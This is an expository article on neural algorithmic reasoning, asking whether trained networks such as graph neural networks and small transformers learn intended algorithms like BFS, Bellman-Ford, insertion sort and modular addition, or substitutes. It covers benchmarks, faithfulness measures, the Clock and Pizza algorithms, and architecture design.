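# Do Trained Neural Networks Execute the Intended Algorithm?

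## What it means for a network to execute an algorithm

A neural network can learn to sort lists or find shortest routes from examples alone. Researchers run a known procedure, the reference algorithm, on many small inputs, record the inputs and outputs, and adjust the network's weights until its outputs match. The field that does this systematically is called neural algorithmic reasoning. Part of its appeal is that a textbook algorithm works on inputs of any size, so a network that had learned the procedure itself should also work on lists and graphs much larger than any in its training data. This property is called size generalization, and networks often lack it. A network can get every training answer right by using a different computation, a substitute, and some substitutes fail on longer or unfamiliar inputs.

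Telling the two apart requires both experiments and a definition of "executing an algorithm." Correct answers alone are not enough, but it is surprisingly hard to say what else the definition should require. Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty whenever they claim that a system behaves well for the reason they intended.

### Functions and algorithms

A function assigns an output to each input. Sorting is a function that takes [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] to [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. An algorithm is a series of steps for computing the output. Insertion sort works from left to right and inserts each item into its place among those already sorted, so it passes through [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], [2, 4, 5, 3, 1] and [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] before it finishes. Merge sort sorts short stretches of the list and then merges neighbouring stretches, so it passes through [2, 5, 3, 4, 1] and [2, 3, 4, 5, 1]. Both algorithms give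 the same output for every list, so testing outputs can't tell them apart. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2022) makes this point about sorting algorithms in general, which have identical outputs and can be distinguished only by their intermediate states.

Deciding whether two programs execute the same algorithm requires a rule for how much their steps can differ. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms between programs and functions. At one extreme every program is its own algorithm, and at the other all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm. Neither extreme is much use, and it is hard to find a principled point between them. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers an equivalence relation that fits intuition reasonably well for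 one narrow class of programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise equivalence relation can capture sameness of algorithms in general.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 6 and 20, the version that uses division replaces 20 with its remainder on division by 6, which is 2. Since 2 divides 6, the answer is 2. Euclid's own version subtracts instead, and goes from (6, 20) through (6, 14), (6, 8), (6, 2) and (4, 2) to (2, 2). Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although the second takes several steps to do what the first does in one. Another example is how Blass sorts exam papers. He splits the stack into small piles, sorts each pile by insertion, and merges the piles. If one pile holds the whole stack, this is insertion sort. If each pile is a single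 paper, it is merge sort. A small change in pile size never seems to change the algorithm, but enough small changes turn insertion sort into merge sort.

The question "Is this network running insertion sort?" can be answered only after someone specifies which steps count. A claim that a network executes an algorithm therefore has to state the level of detail at which it applies.

### Three kinds of match

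The weakest requirement is that the network give the same outputs as the reference algorithm. How often it does so is its effectiveness.

A stronger requirement is that the network pass through the same intermediate states as the algorithm. Such a network works in steps and carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. If it is running insertion sort on the list above, its hidden state after the third step should somehow encode [2, 3, 4, 5, 1].

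The strongest requirement is that the network get from one state to the next by the same internal mechanism. Suppose two networks search a graph outward from a starting point, and both mark node C as reached at step 2. One does so because a neighbour of C was reached at step 1. The other has picked up the regularity that in small graphs nearly everything is within two steps. Their states agree and their mechanisms don't. To see the difference an experimenter has to interfere, for instance by deleting the record that C's neighbour was reached and checking whether C still comes up as reached. (Causal abstraction is the formal version of this kind of test.)

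In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) define faithfulness as how closely the inner workings of a learned algorithm resemble those of the original. A faithful network should score perfectly at every length, its hidden states should contain the information the algorithm tracks, and its parts should do the algorithm's operations. The paper treats all three as evidence of faithfulness.

Comparing a network with an algorithm by state or mechanism, unlike comparing their outputs, requires a stated mapping between the two. For each node, the algorithm might store a single bit, "reached" or "not reached", while the network stores 128 unlabeled numbers. The mapping must specify which pattern in those numbers stands for "reached". In practice, the mapping is a decoder, a small extra layer that predicts the algorithm's state from the network's hidden state.

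A decoder can distort the comparison by being too weak or too strong. A weak decoder may miss information that the network represents. Saldyt and Kambhampati found that an accurate search network soon went wrong in predicting intermediate states, but they allowed that the decoding might be at fault rather than the network's representation. A decoder with enough capacity can run the search itself, so the hidden state need only hold the input graph and a step count. This concern is plausible, since Saldyt and Kambhampati also noticed a surprising amount of computation in their networks' decoding layers. A mapping is therefore informative only if it is simple and the experimenter fixes it before looking at the test results.

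Even with a good mapping, a match can hold at one level of detail and fail at a finer one. The textbook version of insertion sort moves each new item left one place at a time, which takes eight swaps on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1]. The training data of Veličković and colleagues contain only the four placements, because a network that compares an item with all the others at once can find the right slot in a single step. A network could therefore reproduce all four recorded states without performing anything like a swap. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, built a network for the textbook version, which swaps neighbouring items one pair at a time. Although both versions are insertion sort by any ordinary standard, a network that faithfully executes one does not faithfully execute the other.

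### Message passing and the encode-process-decode design

Most networks in the field are graph neural networks. Their input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and they keep one vector for each node. The usual design has three parts. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, write step $t$ for an algorithm $A$ as

$$z_i^{(t)} = f_A\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E^{(t)}\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} = g_A\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big).$$

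The encoder $f_A$ combines the current input $x_i$ at node $i$ with that node's hidden state from the previous step. The processor $P$ takes the encoded nodes $Z$ and the edge features $E$ (edge weights, for example) and produces the new hidden states $H$. The decoder $g_A$ computes a prediction $y_i$ for each node. These steps then repeat with the same weights. In these experiments the encoder and decoder were linear maps, so most of the computation was left to the processor.

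Inside the processor, nodes exchange messages:

$$h_i^{(t)} = U\Big(z_i^{(t)},\ \max_{(j,i)\in E} M\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ji}\big)\Big).$$

A learned function $M$ computes a message for every edge from $j$ to $i$. Node $i$ takes the maximum over its incoming messages, entry by entry, and a second learned function $U$ combines the result with the node's current state. Some designs use a sum or an average instead of the maximum. Since $M$ and $U$ are the same for every node and every step, and a maximum works for any number of neighbours, the same weights can run on graphs of any size, although the equations don't guarantee that the results will be correct.

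Training can use more than the final answer. A hint is the reference algorithm's intermediate state at one step, and the full sequence of such states is a trace. The network predicts the next hint at each step, and its training loss adds up the errors, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}.$$

In the standard set-up, the predicted hint then becomes part of the next step's input. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) did this throughout training, while the earlier baselines replaced the network's prediction with the true hint half the time to keep training stable. There is no true hint at test time, so one wrong prediction can spoil the steps after it. Hints are meant to push the network towards the algorithm's own steps, but whether they also improve accuracy is disputed.

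### Two searches on a five-node graph

An example graph has five nodes, A to E, with these edge weights: A–B 4, A–C 1, B–C 2, B–D 1, C–D 5, D–E 3. Both algorithms start from A.

Breadth-first search (BFS) ignores the weights. Each node holds one bit, and a node's bit becomes 1 as soon as any neighbour's bit is 1. Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths. Each node holds the length of the best route from A found so far, starting at 0 for A and infinity elsewhere, and in every round each node checks whether going through a neighbour would be shorter:

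$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(x_i^{(t)},\ \min_{(j,i)\in E}\big(x_j^{(t)} + e_{ji}\big)\Big).$$

It also keeps a pointer to the neighbour that gave the best route, the node's predecessor. By convention A points to itself. The hints, with nodes always in the order A, B, C, D, E, are:

| Step | BFS: reached? | Bellman-Ford: distance | Bellman-Ford: predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 ∞ ∞ ∞ ∞ | A – – – – |
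| 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 4 1 ∞ ∞ | A A A – – |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 3 1 5 ∞ | A C A B – |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 3 1 4 8 | A C A B D |
| 4 | finished | 0 3 1 4 7 | A C A B D |

BFS finishes in three steps, but Bellman-Ford needs four because it revises earlier distance estimates. At step 1, the best known route to B is the direct edge, of length 4. At step 2, Bellman-Ford finds a shorter route through C, of length 1 + 2 = 3. In the same step, it computes D's distance from B's old value (4 + 1 = 5). It corrects D's distance to 4 at step 3 and E's distance at step 4. A fifth step would change nothing. A network that output 3 for B at step 1 would have the correct final distance but would not be executing Bellman-Ford, which gives 4 at that step.

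BFS also returns a tree of pointers, in which each node points to the neighbour that first reached it. B and C point to A, D points to B, and E points to D. D could equally point to C, but the benchmarks break such ties by node order. Bellman-Ford's final pointers are the same except that B points to C. So a network that ran BFS when it should have run Bellman-Ford would get four of the five pointers right here and score 80%.

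The same graph shows how much the mapping matters. Ibarz and colleagues remark that BFS amounts to Bellman-Ford with constant edge weights. If every weight is 1, the Bellman-Ford distances after the first step are 0, 1, 1, ∞, ∞. These differ from the BFS hint 1 1 1 0 0, but mapping finite distances to 1 and infinite ones to 0 makes them agree with BFS at every step. A network that counts hops therefore matches the states of BFS under that mapping, even though it also tracks distances, which BFS never needs.

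Depth-first search (DFS), the third algorithm that recurs in this literature, follows one path as far as possible before backing up to try another. It therefore handles one node at a time and has to store the path back.

In practice, a network can produce the right output after passing through wrong intermediate states. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues trained networks on both BFS and Bellman-Ford, using graphs of 20 nodes, and tested them on graphs of 100. They scored the BFS bits both at the last step and averaged over all steps. A network that combined messages by attention (a learned weighted average) got 99.97% of the bits right at the last step but only 92.34% over all steps. A network that took the maximum of the messages got 99.80% at the last step and 99.92% over all steps, so it was marginally worse on final answers but clearly better along the way. On a connected graph, the correct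 final BFS state marks every node as reached, so a network that marks nodes too early or too late can still end in the right state.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of tasks. One is CLRS-30, named after the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30 algorithms, including four sorting methods, string matching, several geometric procedures and a dozen or so graph algorithms. They left out problems for which nobody can reliably compute the right answer on large inputs, tasks whose answer is a number, and algorithms, such as merge sort, that need memory beyond the input items. The benchmark represents every task as a graph. In sorting, each list item is a node, and by default every node can send messages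 to every other.

Each algorithm has 1,000 training traces and 32 validation traces, all on inputs of 16 nodes. The validation inputs are in distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training inputs. The test inputs have 64 nodes and are out of distribution. On 16 nodes, the network that took the maximum over messages scored above 90% on nearly every task. On 64 nodes, the best of five architectures averaged just over 50% across the 30 algorithms. Scores at this size varied widely between algorithms, and the network that took the maximum scored 99.9% on BFS but 6.5% on DFS. Ibarz and colleagues later raised the average by more than 20 percentage points, with changes that included training on a mix of sizes up to 16.

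An algorithm should work at any size, so a fourfold increase is a modest test, and the larger graphs in CLRS-30 also come from the same random generator as the small ones. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) tests networks on graphs of 1,600 nodes after training on at most 16. Its six graph algorithms need messages only along the graph's real edges, which saves enough memory to test at that size. Four of them (BFS, DFS, Dijkstra's shortest paths and a spanning-tree algorithm) come from CLRS-30. The 15 test sets cover five sizes in each of three families: random graphs like those in training, "small-world" graphs (rings with a few rewired links), and Delaunay graphs (flat triangulated meshes).

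They also report two scores that can differ widely. Node accuracy is the share of nodes with the right pointer, and graph accuracy is the share of graphs with no errors. Their best BFS network, trained without hints, had a node accuracy of 99.2% on random graphs of 1,600 nodes. That means about 13 wrong pointers in a typical graph, and hardly any of the larger graphs were entirely correct. On Delaunay graphs of the same size, its node accuracy was 55.6%.

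Search depth may partly explain that drop. A bigger graph does not necessarily take more steps to search. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, drew graphs with the benchmark's own generator and measured how far the farthest node was from the start. The distance averaged about three or four hops in the random graphs, even at 800 nodes, and was 17 in Delaunay graphs of that size. A high score on large random graphs is therefore weak evidence that a network can keep a search going for many steps.

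### Effective and faithful

Saldyt and Kambhampati plot learned algorithms along two axes, effectiveness and faithfulness, and all four combinations are possible. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built networks that are both effective and faithful. They forced every node and edge into one of a small, fixed set of states after each step, trained on hints, and got perfect scores on the SALSA-CLRS problems. The discrete states also let them prove that the learned procedure is correct for any input. The DFS networks that Saldyt and Kambhampati trained were neither effective nor faithful, and averaged about 12% on larger graphs.

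A network can also be faithful and ineffective if it follows the right procedure but has a flaw in its arithmetic. If the weight of B–C in the example were 2.9, the route to B through C would have length 3.9, and the direct edge would have length 4. A network that runs Bellman-Ford but adds 0.2 too much at every sum would compute these lengths as 4.3 and 4.2, and would wrongly choose the direct edge.

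Networks that are effective but unfaithful cause the most confusion. Saldyt and Kambhampati put their BFS networks in this category because the networks averaged about 95% on larger graphs, but their internal steps soon stopped resembling those of BFS. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found something similar in the CLRS-30 baseline for insertion sort. They took its hidden states partway through a run and fed them to the decoder that normally produces the final answer. By step 10, the states decoded to a fully sorted list for 52 of 64 inputs, whereas insertion sort itself needed 14 or 15 steps, so the network wasn't inserting items one at a time.

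An unfaithful network isn't necessarily fragile. A network that had learned merge sort from insertion sort's examples would be unfaithful but would sort lists of every length. The hop-counting version of BFS is also a correct procedure for every graph, though a network trained on shallow graphs might handle a count of 40 badly because its training included no counts that high. In the CLRS-30 tests, insertion sort scores at length 64 ranged from about 20% to 71% depending on the architecture, so the networks clearly made errors, but the scores don't show that the early sorting caused them. Matching the training data closely doesn't guarantee correct results on other inputs either. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained BFS networks that reproduced every hint on all 6,000 of their training graphs and still made errors on deep ones.

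## Different algorithms that fit the same training data

No finite set of training examples can rule out errors like those on deep graphs, because many functions agree on the examples and differ on other inputs. Even a complete set of inputs and outputs would determine only the function, which several algorithms could compute. The algorithm a network learns therefore also depends on its architecture, the regularization (usually weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training), and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

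How much the choice of algorithm matters depends on the task. Networks trained to add on a clock face can use different algorithms and all be right on every input. Language models trained to follow a series of shuffles also learn different algorithms, but one of them fails sooner as inputs get longer.

### Modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with modulus 12, 8 + 7 = 3. With modulus $p$ there are only $p^2$ possible pairs of inputs, so a network could memorize all the answers. Small networks often start by memorizing the training pairs and do no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, they start getting the unseen pairs right too, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm one such network was using. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu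 and colleagues, 2023) named that algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza.

Both procedures first place each number $a$ on a circle, using the vector $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. The numbers are in their usual order around the circle when $k = 1$ and in a different order for other values of $k$.

The Clock adds the two angles, using the identities

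$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by how well its angle matches the sum:

$$Q_c = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

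The Pizza needs no products of the inputs. It averages the two vectors, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line it is. The factor in front may be negative, so the average can point either way along the line. Absolute values remove that ambiguity. They also double the angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ (the two never differ by more than about 0.17). If the average is $(x, y)$, the network can compute

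$$u = |x| - |y|, \qquad v = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and score each answer by

$$Q_c = u\cos wc + v\sin wc \approx \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score times a strength that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On a twelve-hour dial with $k = 1$, three sums come out like this:

| Sum | Clock: cosine and sine of the total angle | Average of the two vectors | Pizza: $(u, v)$ |
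|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.68, −0.68) | (0, 0.97) |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0.26) |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | (0.50, 0.87) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The Clock treats 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 identically. The Pizza gets the right direction for both, but its signal for 10 + 5 is about a quarter as strong. For 10 + 4, the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, so their average is the centre and the Pizza gives all twelve answers a score of zero.

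Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. Their Pizza network compensated by running several copies of the procedure in parallel, each on a circle with a different $k$. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% with three. It had also learned three companion circles, on which the numbers that were nearly opposite on the original circles are close together. With all six circles, it got every answer right.

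### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers in detail. They differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between input positions. One had ordinary attention, which computes its mixing weights from the inputs themselves and can therefore supply the products that the Clock needs. The other had constant attention, which adds the inputs together, so its only nonlinear operation was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This network learned the Pizza, which uses an absolute value that two ReLUs can compute.

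Two measurements distinguished the networks. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the vectors for $a$ and $b$, so a small change to either vector should affect the scores in the same way. The average similarity of these effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The second measurement was the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, divided by its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 with constant attention, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

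Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. But the architecture didn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, the researchers trained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that met their criteria for a Pizza. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers didn't explain their algorithms.

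All of these networks were reliable. Zhong and colleagues trained them on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers below 59, tested them on the other 20%, and discarded any network that missed a test pair. A network that gets both sets right is correct on every possible input, whatever procedure it uses.

Later work has clarified the roles of the seed and of regularization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that frequencies (values of $k$) compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that which one wins depends on their sizes and phases at the start of training. Weight decay then removes the others. The use of waves seems to be much more general than any one way of combining them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.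 *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found them in a transformer and two plain feedforward networks. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy of the number vectors in the transformer, but only about 75% in the feedforward networks. That comparison used one seed for each network, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Are they really two algorithms?

The contrast between Clock and Pizza has not held up well. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders, each of which narrows the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the network does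 a rough version of this by narrowing the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and several circles together single out one number. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fit that curve closely.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the frequency they examined, these inputs formed a flat disc, as averaging would produce, rather than the Clock's circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers whether attention was constant or ordinary.

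In McCracken and colleagues' own appendix, however, the similarity measure from 2023 still differs strongly between the two kinds of attention, and under ordinary attention a few neurons carry a term in $a + b$ that a plain average can't produce. Ordinary attention therefore seems to do some multiplying, though less than a pure Clock would need. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail, as with Blass's piles of exam papers. McCracken and colleagues make a similar comparison, with breadth-first search programmed in two ways.

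The choice of measuring tool can also make two algorithms look more different than they are. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found a dense, disordered mix of frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this disorder to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition rather than multiplication. The right transform shows that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition of exponents, which it carries out on a circle. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

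### Following a series of shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task in which the choice of algorithm affects the answers, unlike in modular addition. Their models read a series of shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the current order after each one. The training sequences contained 100 shuffles. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

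A person would probably apply the shuffles one at a time. A transformer that applied one shuffle per layer could handle only as many shuffles as it has layers, and Li and colleagues found no sign of this method. Some models instead learned what looks like an associative scan. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and grouping them differently doesn't change the result, so a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in one layer, combine the results in the next, and so on. The number of shuffles combined doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

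Other models computed the parity of the result first. A shuffle is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. The parity of a series of shuffles depends only on how many of them are odd, not their order, so it is easy to compute in a few layers. If three objects start in the order ABC and go through two odd shuffles and any number of even ones, the result is even, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and these models then used a scan to choose among the rest.

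Li and colleagues used several methods to tell the two mechanisms apart:

- They trained simple linear decoders on each layer. In the parity models, the parity of the result was readable from early layers. In the scan models, it was readable only at the last layer or not at all.
- They ran a model on a series with its opening shuffle changed, and pasted in the activations that the original series had produced at the first few positions of one layer. In a scan model, the stretch they had to paste to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth. In a parity model, there was also a middle range in which pasting recovered part of the answer but left the parity wrong.
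- They looked for attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles. In the parity models, the best such head did so at more than 80% of the sequence lengths tested. In the scan models, no head got above about 6%.

They caution that these signs are necessary for each mechanism but don't prove that a model uses it, and that the real computation is probably messier. The division into two groups is still fairly convincing, because every model with the scan's decoding pattern also had its pasting pattern.

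Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then got worse quickly, but the scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues trained five models from the GPT-2 family on gradually longer series of shuffles. After training on 25 shuffles, all five were perfect at that length. The two that had learned the scan could already handle 50, but the three that had learned parity could not. In the parity models, the predicted order still had the right parity at lengths where the order itself was wrong, so the scan for the rest of the answer failed before the parity calculation did. Li and colleagues suspect that this scan relies on heuristics or memorization.

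Architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which mechanism a model learned, and size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had been trained on text and the parity mechanism if they started from random weights. In some cases the order of the training data was the only difference between a model that learned one and a model that learned the other. (Transformers that learn to match brackets also split between two rules.)

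An intermediate training task could override these tendencies. Li and colleagues first trained some models to predict the next item in artificial documents made of shuffles instead of words, with different shuffles common in each document. Models that began from random weights then always learned the scan. Training models to report parity first favored the parity mechanism instead, and even switched text-trained Pythia models to it from the scan. Training on documents of random shuffles had no effect, so extra training alone didn't explain these results. Starting with short series had no clear effect either, although one might expect it to make the parity shortcut less useful.

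### The argument from simplicity

Some researchers think training is less arbitrary than these cases suggest. Their model is Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every program that fits the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A general rule is usually much shorter than a table of its results, so this learner gives the rule more weight. If neural networks also favour simpler programs, and the intended algorithm is the simplest one that fits the data, training should find it.

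There is evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated how readily an untrained network expresses each of many small logical functions. Combined with how well each function fits the training examples, these estimates accurately predicted which functions trained networks learned. Grokking is also consistent with this tendency, since weight decay pushes the network to replace a memorized table with a compact rule.

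But "simple" has to mean simple for a particular architecture. The starting preferences that Mingard and colleagues studied come from the architecture, and they deliberately varied those preferences in their experiments. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney (2024) sampled networks with random weights and concluded that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. The bias depends on components such as ReLUs and layer normalization, and other designs can favour functions of any complexity. A product is easy to compute for a network with ordinary attention, while an absolute value is easier for one with only ReLUs, so whether the Clock or the Pizza is simpler depends on the architecture. Program length similarly depends on the programming language. The length of the shortest program in two general-purpose languages differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between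 them. That constant hardly matters when one program is vastly longer than the other, but it can easily reverse the order of two procedures that are each a few lines long.

Mingard and colleagues measure the simplicity of functions rather than algorithms, as does Teney. The Clock and Pizza algorithms compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other.

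Even a clear preference among programs might not decide the outcome, because gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time from their starting values, without comparing all the programs that fit. The online discussion *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* includes the objection that this is a completely different way of learning from updating a prior on the data. The shuffling models support this. Pythia models with the same architecture and the same final task tended towards different mechanisms depending on their earlier training, and the parity models learned parity first and built the rest of their method around it. The two mechanisms may be about equally simple, with chance breaking the tie, but then simplicity gives no reason to expect the one that generalizes better.

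*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) gives a more rigorous version of the hopeful view by bounding prediction error, including out of distribution. The bound applies to Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the network's parameters at once. It limits errors in the output but doesn't identify the steps that produce it.

The argument from simplicity is strongest against memorization, because a table of 3,481 sums is longer than a rule for adding in almost any architecture. The argument is much weaker when several short rules fit the training data. A developer who wants a particular rule will usually have to make its steps easy for the network to learn.

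## Networks built in the shape of the algorithm

Choosing an architecture whose parts correspond to an algorithm's steps can make those steps easier to learn. If the architecture already supplies the algorithm's loops and comparisons, the network only has to learn a few simple operations. This approach has gone furthest with Bellman-Ford. There is now a proof that a network of the right shape, trained to a low enough loss on a few tiny graphs, must compute Bellman-Ford's steps on graphs of every size. But a network of the same shape learned a shortcut when it was also trained on breadth-first search.

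### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called this correspondence algorithmic alignment. They used it to explain why plain feedforward networks, which take the whole input as one long list of numbers, do so much worse than graph neural networks on many reasoning tasks. Feedforward networks can represent the same functions as graph networks, but the paper argues that they have more to learn. To find shortest paths, a graph network only has to learn to add the edge weight to each neighbour's distance and keep the smallest result. Its architecture already applies that update at every node and repeats it, whereas a feedforward network has to learn the entire loop.

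The formal definition counts training examples. Suppose a network contains $n$ modules, each a small feedforward network, and suppose that replacing them with the functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ would make the whole network compute the target $g$. Let $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ with an error below $\epsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. The network aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if

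$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M.$$

A small $M$ means that every step is easy for the module that performs it. Xu and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, $M$ examples are enough to learn the whole task with errors of the same order. One assumption is that each module trains in turn on the correct outputs for its own step, which is close to training on hints. Their experiments trained only on final answers and showed the same pattern.

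In one experiment, networks had to compute the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. A feedforward network got 9% of the test cases right, while a network that processes each treasure separately and adds up the results got 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the feedforward network got every case right, since it only had to subtract the first value from the last. On a different task, finding the two treasures farthest apart, the network that processes treasures separately scored 21%, because the task requires comparing treasures in pairs. Graph networks, which compare pairs, scored above 90%.

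Bellman-Ford needed seven rounds to solve a shortest-path game, but a graph network with four rounds scored 94%, almost the same as one with seven (95%). Xu and colleagues explain that the four-round network aligns with an optimized version of Bellman-Ford. So an architecture that suits one algorithm may suit related algorithms equally well, and high accuracy doesn't establish which of them the network runs. The theorem also covers only test inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on larger graphs.

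Later work tried to make the connection more exact. Bellman-Ford is a form of dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from solutions to smaller ones. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) described dynamic programs and graph networks with the same kind of diagram, so that alignment means that their diagrams match. According to the survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), the exact link still lacked a full formal account.

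### Building in the minimum

Much of the same team turned to inputs outside the training range in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces. Inside the range of the training data, the pieces can follow a curve closely. Outside it, there are no examples to bend the function, and it soon continues in a straight line. More precisely, if $v$ is any direction from the origin and $t$ is the distance travelled along it, then as $t$ grows,

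$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The departure from this slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof applies to extremely wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines also fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99).

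A ReLU network can therefore approximate a square, a cosine or a square root on inputs like those in its training data, but not far beyond them. It can extrapolate a linear function if the training data cover every direction. If some inputs were always positive during training, the network may get even a linear function wrong when those inputs are negative.

Bellman-Ford's update has a linear part, the addition of an edge weight to a distance, and a nonlinear part, the minimum over neighbours. In a network that combines messages by taking their minimum, the learned modules only have to do the addition. In a network that adds the messages up, they somehow have to get a minimum out of a sum. One way would be the approximation

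$$\min(a, b) \approx -\log\big(e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big),$$

which gives 2.87 for 3 and 5. ReLUs can approximate the exponential and the logarithm for route lengths like those in the training data, but will continue both as straight lines for longer ones.

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on shortest paths, using test graphs with new sizes, structures and edge weights. The networks that took a minimum extrapolated well, but the ones that summed did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those in training, so an ordinary test set would have shown little of this difference. Errors were highest when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense, and the researchers suspect that networks trained on such graphs learn degenerate solutions.

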